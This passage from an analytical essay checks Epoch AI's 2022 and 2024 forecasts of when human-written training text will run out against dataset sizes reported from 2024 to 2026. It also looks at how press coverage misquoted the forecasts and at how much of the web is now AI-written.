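A filter can give each document its own number of copies instead of dividing text into two groups. When Fang and colleagues tried this with a pool only twice as large as they needed, they got the best average score by including up to five copies of the top documents and gradually fewer of the others. Keeping the best documents and giving each an equal number of copies did slightly worse.

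A developer who worked this way would never run out of usable text. As compute grew, the developer would repeat the best pages more often and add worse ones, with each addition helping less than the one before. Epoch's 400 trillion tokens are best understood as an estimate of what the web is worth to a model of roughly the size expected in 2028. The larger the model, the more the same pages would be worth.

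## What happened to the 2022 forecast

In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues forecast that the largest training dataset would match the stock of high-quality text, 9 trillion words or about 11 trillion tokens, in early or mid-2024. In March 2024, the software company Databricks released DBRX, a model trained on 12 trillion tokens. Meta's Llama 3 followed in April, trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words. Datasets therefore reached the forecast size within a few months of the forecast date.

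The forecast also implied that datasets would then grow much more slowly and that developers would have used up the high-quality text. But the largest reported dataset more than doubled over the next year, and nobody has measured how much high-quality text is left.

### Reported sizes from 2024 to 2026

Most of the figures in this table up to August 2025 come from Epoch AI's list of notable models. Later figures come mainly from developers' reports and announcements.

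| Model | Released | Trillions of tokens | Notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBRX | March 2024 | 12 | |
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 15 | |
| Qwen2.5 | September 2024 | 18 | Several languages |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | 30 | Model for images as well as text |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | 36 | |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 15.5 | |
| GLM 4.5 | August 2025 | 23 | |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | about 30 | Half from Kimi K2, half new text and images |
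| Trinity Large | Early 2026 | 17 | Up to half written by models |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 33 | Includes code, mathematics and many languages |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | June 2026 | 30 | Described as human-generated |
| Solar Open 2 | July 2026 | 10 | Selected from 20 trillion |
| Motif 3 | August 2026 | 12.5 | More than 15 trillion with other tokenizers |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | August 2026 | over 20 | |

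The upper end of the 2022 range was 17 trillion words, or about 21 trillion tokens. Alibaba had passed it by November 2024 if we count both stages of training for its Qwen2.5-Coder model. The general Qwen2.5 model was trained on 18 trillion tokens and the coding version on 5.5 trillion more, according to a comment quoted by Willison (2024). By April 2025, Llama 4 and Qwen3 had each passed the upper end by a wide margin.

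The table leaves out a much larger entry in Epoch AI's list, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from August 2025, at 150 trillion tokens. The list doesn't mark which sizes are estimates, but this one probably is. The model uses about 5.1 billion parameters per token, so applying the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D to the listed compute of 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP gives 160 trillion tokens, close to the listed size. Such an estimate counts every token the model processed, including repeats and text written by other models.

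### What the counts include

Villalobos and colleagues defined dataset size as the amount of distinct text, while developers usually report how many tokens a model processed. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens and two models trained on 32 and 33 trillion, so the models processed each token in the corpus about once on average. Repetition is harder to estimate for other models. For example, *Motif 3* (2026) describes a mixture that grew from 19 to 57 datasets during training, with proportions that kept changing, so some text may have appeared many times.

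Tokens also vary in length. Motif's tokenizer can merge several words into one token, so Motif's token count would be at least a fifth higher with any of the tokenizers its developers used for comparison. Epoch AI's list also mixes units. It gives DBRX's total as 9 trillion, apparently 12 trillion tokens converted to words, but Llama 3's as 15 trillion tokens.

Some token totals include images. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 15.5 trillion training tokens. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the developer, Moonshot AI, then made Kimi K2.5 by training the model on another 15 trillion tokens of text and other media. Most of these added tokens are probably text, because *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) recommends mixing in images early but in low proportions.

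Synthetic text makes a bigger difference. Arcee AI trained Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens, and the company that prepared the dataset generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for it. If all of these went into training, people wrote fewer than 9 trillion of the tokens, which is below even the 2022 median for high-quality text.

This problem doesn't seem to affect two counts. Tramel's tracker of synthetic pretraining data lists the largest Llama 3.1 model at 15.6 trillion text tokens, none of them synthetic. Microsoft (2026) describes the 30 trillion tokens behind MAI-Thinking-1 as human-generated data from public and licensed sources, including web pages and GitHub code. The MAI-Thinking-1 total is about 40% more than the upper end of the 2022 range.

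### An accurate date from an inaccurate trend

The starting size and growth rate in the 2022 paper imply that the largest training dataset would have 4.4 trillion words in April 2024, but Llama 3's had nearly three times as many. The largest reported dataset grew about 3.2-fold a year from Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens in March 2022 to Llama 3.

The published date was still close because other errors offset the low growth rate. The starting dataset was too large, and the published median was more than a year earlier than the paper's stated inputs imply. The accurate date is therefore weak evidence that the method was sound.

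### Growth after April 2024

Once datasets in the 2022 model reached the stock, they could grow by only 4 to 5% a year. At that rate, the largest dataset would have grown from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in April 2024 to less than 16 trillion a year later, but Qwen3 had 36 trillion. That was a 2.4-fold increase, the same as the yearly growth rate that Villalobos and colleagues calculated in 2024 from past datasets. Uncertainty about the stock does not explain the error, because growth should have slowed at 21 trillion tokens even if the highest estimate had been right.

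Reported dataset sizes then stopped rising. None of the 2026 models in the table exceeds Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens. This looks like the slowdown predicted in 2022, but it came a year later than predicted, with datasets three times the expected size. A shortage of text is only one possible cause.

Developers may have had little reason to add more text. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case 49 billion out of 1.6 trillion. Its training therefore took about

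6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

For that much compute, the square-root rule gives a dataset of 5.7 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek used almost six times that. By the same rule, DeepSeek could increase its compute more than thirtyfold before it needed a larger dataset. These multiples are rough, because the rule comes from experiments with models that use all of their parameters for every token. Smaller models exceed the rule by even more. NVIDIA (2026) reports training Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which uses 3 billion parameters for each token, on more than 20 trillion tokens.

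Some developers also chose to train on less text than they had. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Korean model's developers cut a pool of 20 trillion tokens to 10 trillion, selecting for quality and rarity. A developer limited mainly by a lack of text would be unlikely to discard half of it.

Compute has shifted towards reasoning training, in which a model practices on problems whose answers a program can check. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, suggested that this shift could slow the growth of human-written datasets. For DeepSeek's R1, Epoch AI estimated that tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems led to trillions of tokens of generated training data. Developers can therefore keep increasing compute without collecting much more human text.

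Secrecy may also explain part of the slowdown in the table. The 2024 paper left out GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra because their developers did not report dataset sizes, and many of the largest developers still keep them secret. Most of the models in the table are publicly downloadable, so they are weak evidence of how large the biggest datasets at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google are.

### Whether the good text is gone

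Developers exhausted high-quality text in spring 2024 by the 2022 paper's test, which is based only on size. A year later, the largest dataset was more than three times as large as the estimated stock. If none of the text was repeated, either the larger datasets included text outside the definition of high-quality or the stock was larger than Epoch had estimated.

Whether the 2022 forecast was right depends on how strictly we read its definition of high-quality text. If the definition covers web pages that a developer has filtered with simple rules, nearly all of Microsoft's 30 trillion tokens are high-quality text, and the forecast's estimate of the supply was too low. If only books, papers and web pages vetted by readers qualify, we can't tell whether developers have used most of the supply, because their token totals don't show how many of the world's books or papers a model has trained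 on.

Microsoft's crawl suggests that a great deal of web text is still available. Willison (2026) quotes the company's report as saying that it crawled and parsed about 1.2 trillion pages. With Epoch's averages of 7,000 bytes per page and 4 bytes per token, these pages would contain

1.2 trillion × 7,000 / 4 = 2,100 trillion tokens.

The whole training set was only 1.4% of that, so Microsoft must have used an even smaller share of the crawled text. The crawl has nearly five times as many pages as Epoch's median estimate for Google's index, though it probably includes copies and pages that a search engine would not list. Microsoft's selection may also have thrown out usable text.

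The purchases of printed books and the turn to PDFs suggest that some kinds of text are getting harder to obtain. Some websites have also restricted the use of their text. Fortune (2025) reports that the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group led from MIT, studied 14,000 web domains and found that restrictions affected up to 45% of the material in some datasets. These restrictions reduce the amount of text that developers can collect with permission, which neither of Epoch's forecasts was meant to measure. Fortune also quotes Villalobos as saying that he did not think anyone at the large AI companies was panicking.

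It is too early to test the rest of the 2022 forecast. The low-quality stock was expected to last until at least 2030, and the 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow scaling applied to the period up to 2040.

### The 2026 position on the 2024 curve

The 2024 forecast can be checked in the same way, although its median exhaustion year, 2028, is still ahead. If datasets had grown 2.4-fold a year from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, the largest dataset would have had close to 100 trillion tokens in June 2026 and about 150 trillion in December. The largest dataset in the table is about a quarter of the December figure and 9% of the 400-trillion-token stock.

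If datasets resumed growing 2.4-fold a year from 36 trillion tokens in December 2026, they would reach 400 trillion in the autumn of 2029. From April 2024 to December 2026, however, the largest reported size rose only about 1.4-fold a year on average. At that rate, datasets would not match the stock until 2034, two years after the end of Epoch's 80% interval.

The undisclosed datasets could be closer to the curve. The largest training run cited in Mohri and colleagues' study of unfiltered text used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. For that much compute, the square-root rule gives a dataset of 40 trillion tokens, or about 90 trillion with the fivefold overtraining that Villalobos and colleagues considered reasonable. Both figures are far below 400 trillion. The 150 trillion tokens listed for gpt-oss-120b would be well above the curve for August 2025. If that figure is right, it must include a lot of repeated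 or synthetic text, because by Epoch's estimate there are only about 100 trillion distinct tokens of usable human text.

Epoch AI's later work has changed these numbers only slightly. *AI in 2030* keeps the stock at 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens and puts dataset growth for frontier models at 2.7-fold a year. At this higher rate, the hand calculation from Llama 3 gives the summer of 2027 instead of early 2028. The report gives no median year. Epoch AI warns in it that training runs could use all public human text before 2030, but expects that images, video and synthetic data could supply enough material for compute to keep growing until then. By its rough calculation, images, video and audio could make the public stock at least ten times larger, if training on them improves models enough.

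### How the press and later reports quoted the dates

Early coverage defined the two grades more simply than the paper did. The Week's *All-powerful, ever-pervasive AI is running out of internet* quotes MIT Technology Review, which covered the forecast in November 2022, describing high-quality text as better written and often the work of professionals. The article gives social media posts as an example of low-quality data, but in the 2022 paper, user-generated web content made up about half of a typical high-quality dataset. The Week reports that high-quality text could run out by 2026 and does not mention the 2024 revision.

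In the 2022 forecast, 2026 was close to the latest plausible date for exhausting high-quality text. In the 2024 forecast, it was the earliest date in the 80% interval for exhausting the new stock. On the day the revision came out, O'Brien (2024) reported for the Associated Press in *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data* that text could run out as early as 2026. He gave the full range of 2026 to 2032 and explained that the earlier paper had forecast a more imminent cutoff for high-quality text. But he left out the 2028 median, so a reader who remembered the old headline could easily conclude that little had changed.

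O'Brien also described training several times on the same text as "overtraining". Epoch uses the word for a different practice, which exhausts the stock of text sooner, whereas repeating text makes the stock last longer.

Some later sources have applied the old label, "high-quality", to the new dates. Data Stewards (2026), a training site for people who manage data, describes a section of Stanford's AI Index for 2026 on "peak data", the point at which high-quality human text is effectively exhausted, and gives a projected range of 2026 to 2032. *AI's Data Drought*, a June 2026 newsletter by rokosbas, likewise attributes to Epoch AI a forecast that "high-quality public text" could run out in those years.

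Epoch is partly responsible for this wording. In their 2024 web summary, Villalobos and colleagues called the new stock the "high-quality data stock" and wrote that it included only text good enough for training. They meant usable web text, but a reader who knows the 2022 paper or its press coverage will probably think of books and newspapers. *The AI revolution is running out of data. What can researchers do?* (2025), a feature in Nature, encourages the same confusion by describing high-quality text as the kind found in books or journalism and then giving Epoch's 2028 date for a much wider stock.

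Two articles from 2026 contain more serious mistakes. 凤凰网's *AI正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (2026), an August article on a Chinese news portal, presents the 2022 and 2024 forecasts as if both were current. It gives 2026 to 2032 as the range for when public text runs out, and adds that high-quality text could run out in 2026, two years before public text as a whole. The two-year gap appears to come from subtracting the 2022 paper's main date from the 2024 median, but Villalobos and colleagues had stopped treating high-quality text as a separate stock before they calculated that median.

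*The Data Wall* (2026), an anonymous web page updated in June, presents the 2022 forecast as fact, attributing to Epoch AI the claim that high-quality text ran out before 2026. It also describes fivefold overtraining as current practice for frontier models. In the 2024 paper, Villalobos and colleagues used that figure for a scenario that began in 2025.

### AI-written pages in a stock of human text

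Both forecasts concern text written by people, but more of the web now comes from language models. In a Pew Research Center study published in August 2026, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Chavda and colleagues (2026) ran almost half a million English pages from five years of Common Crawl through Open Pangram, a program that looks for words and phrases typical of AI writing. In a random sample of 10,000 pages from July 2026, 10% showed significant signs that AI had written or substantially edited them. The share had been rising since ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

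With 10,000 pages, the sampling error is only about 0.6 percentage points either way. The detector's mistakes matter more, because it can flag formulaic human writing as AI and miss AI text that someone has edited.

Data Stewards cites a much higher figure from the AI Index, that AI may generate more than half of new online content. Both figures could be right, because Pew's sample includes pages from before 2022 that are still online. If AI wrote half of the recent pages and none of the older ones, Pew's 10% would mean that recent pages made up a fifth of the sample.

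If datasets grew 2.4-fold a year, removing a tenth of the text from Epoch's stock would make it run out only about six weeks sooner, and removing half would make it run out nine or ten months sooner. Developers can also keep using crawls made before 2022, so AI-generated pages do not replace the human text they have already collected.

AI-written pages have a greater effect on estimates of how fast the stock of text is growing. Villalobos and colleagues assumed in 2024 that the web's text would grow by up to 10% a year, even though Google's index had stayed roughly the same size for a decade. If the index still isn't growing and AI writes a rising share of its pages, the amount of human text in it is shrinking.

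Pew's figure also describes pages before developers filter them. AI text is usually fluent and grammatical, so it may pass ordinary quality rules more often than human text, which would make its share of a filtered dataset higher than 10%. DeepSeek's developers remove templated and bulk-generated pages, but a single well-written AI article could still get through. Microsoft describes its training data as human-generated, but for any page written since 2022, that description depends on the same kind of detection.

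Pages that people write with AI help are harder to classify. Pew groups pages that AI has substantially edited with pages that AI wrote from scratch, while Epoch's definition of human text has no rule for either. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues excluded AI text from their estimate based on internet users, but their main estimate counts pages regardless of who wrote them. To repeat the main estimate for human text in 2026, they would have to decide how much AI editing disqualifies a page and then rely on a detector to apply that rule.
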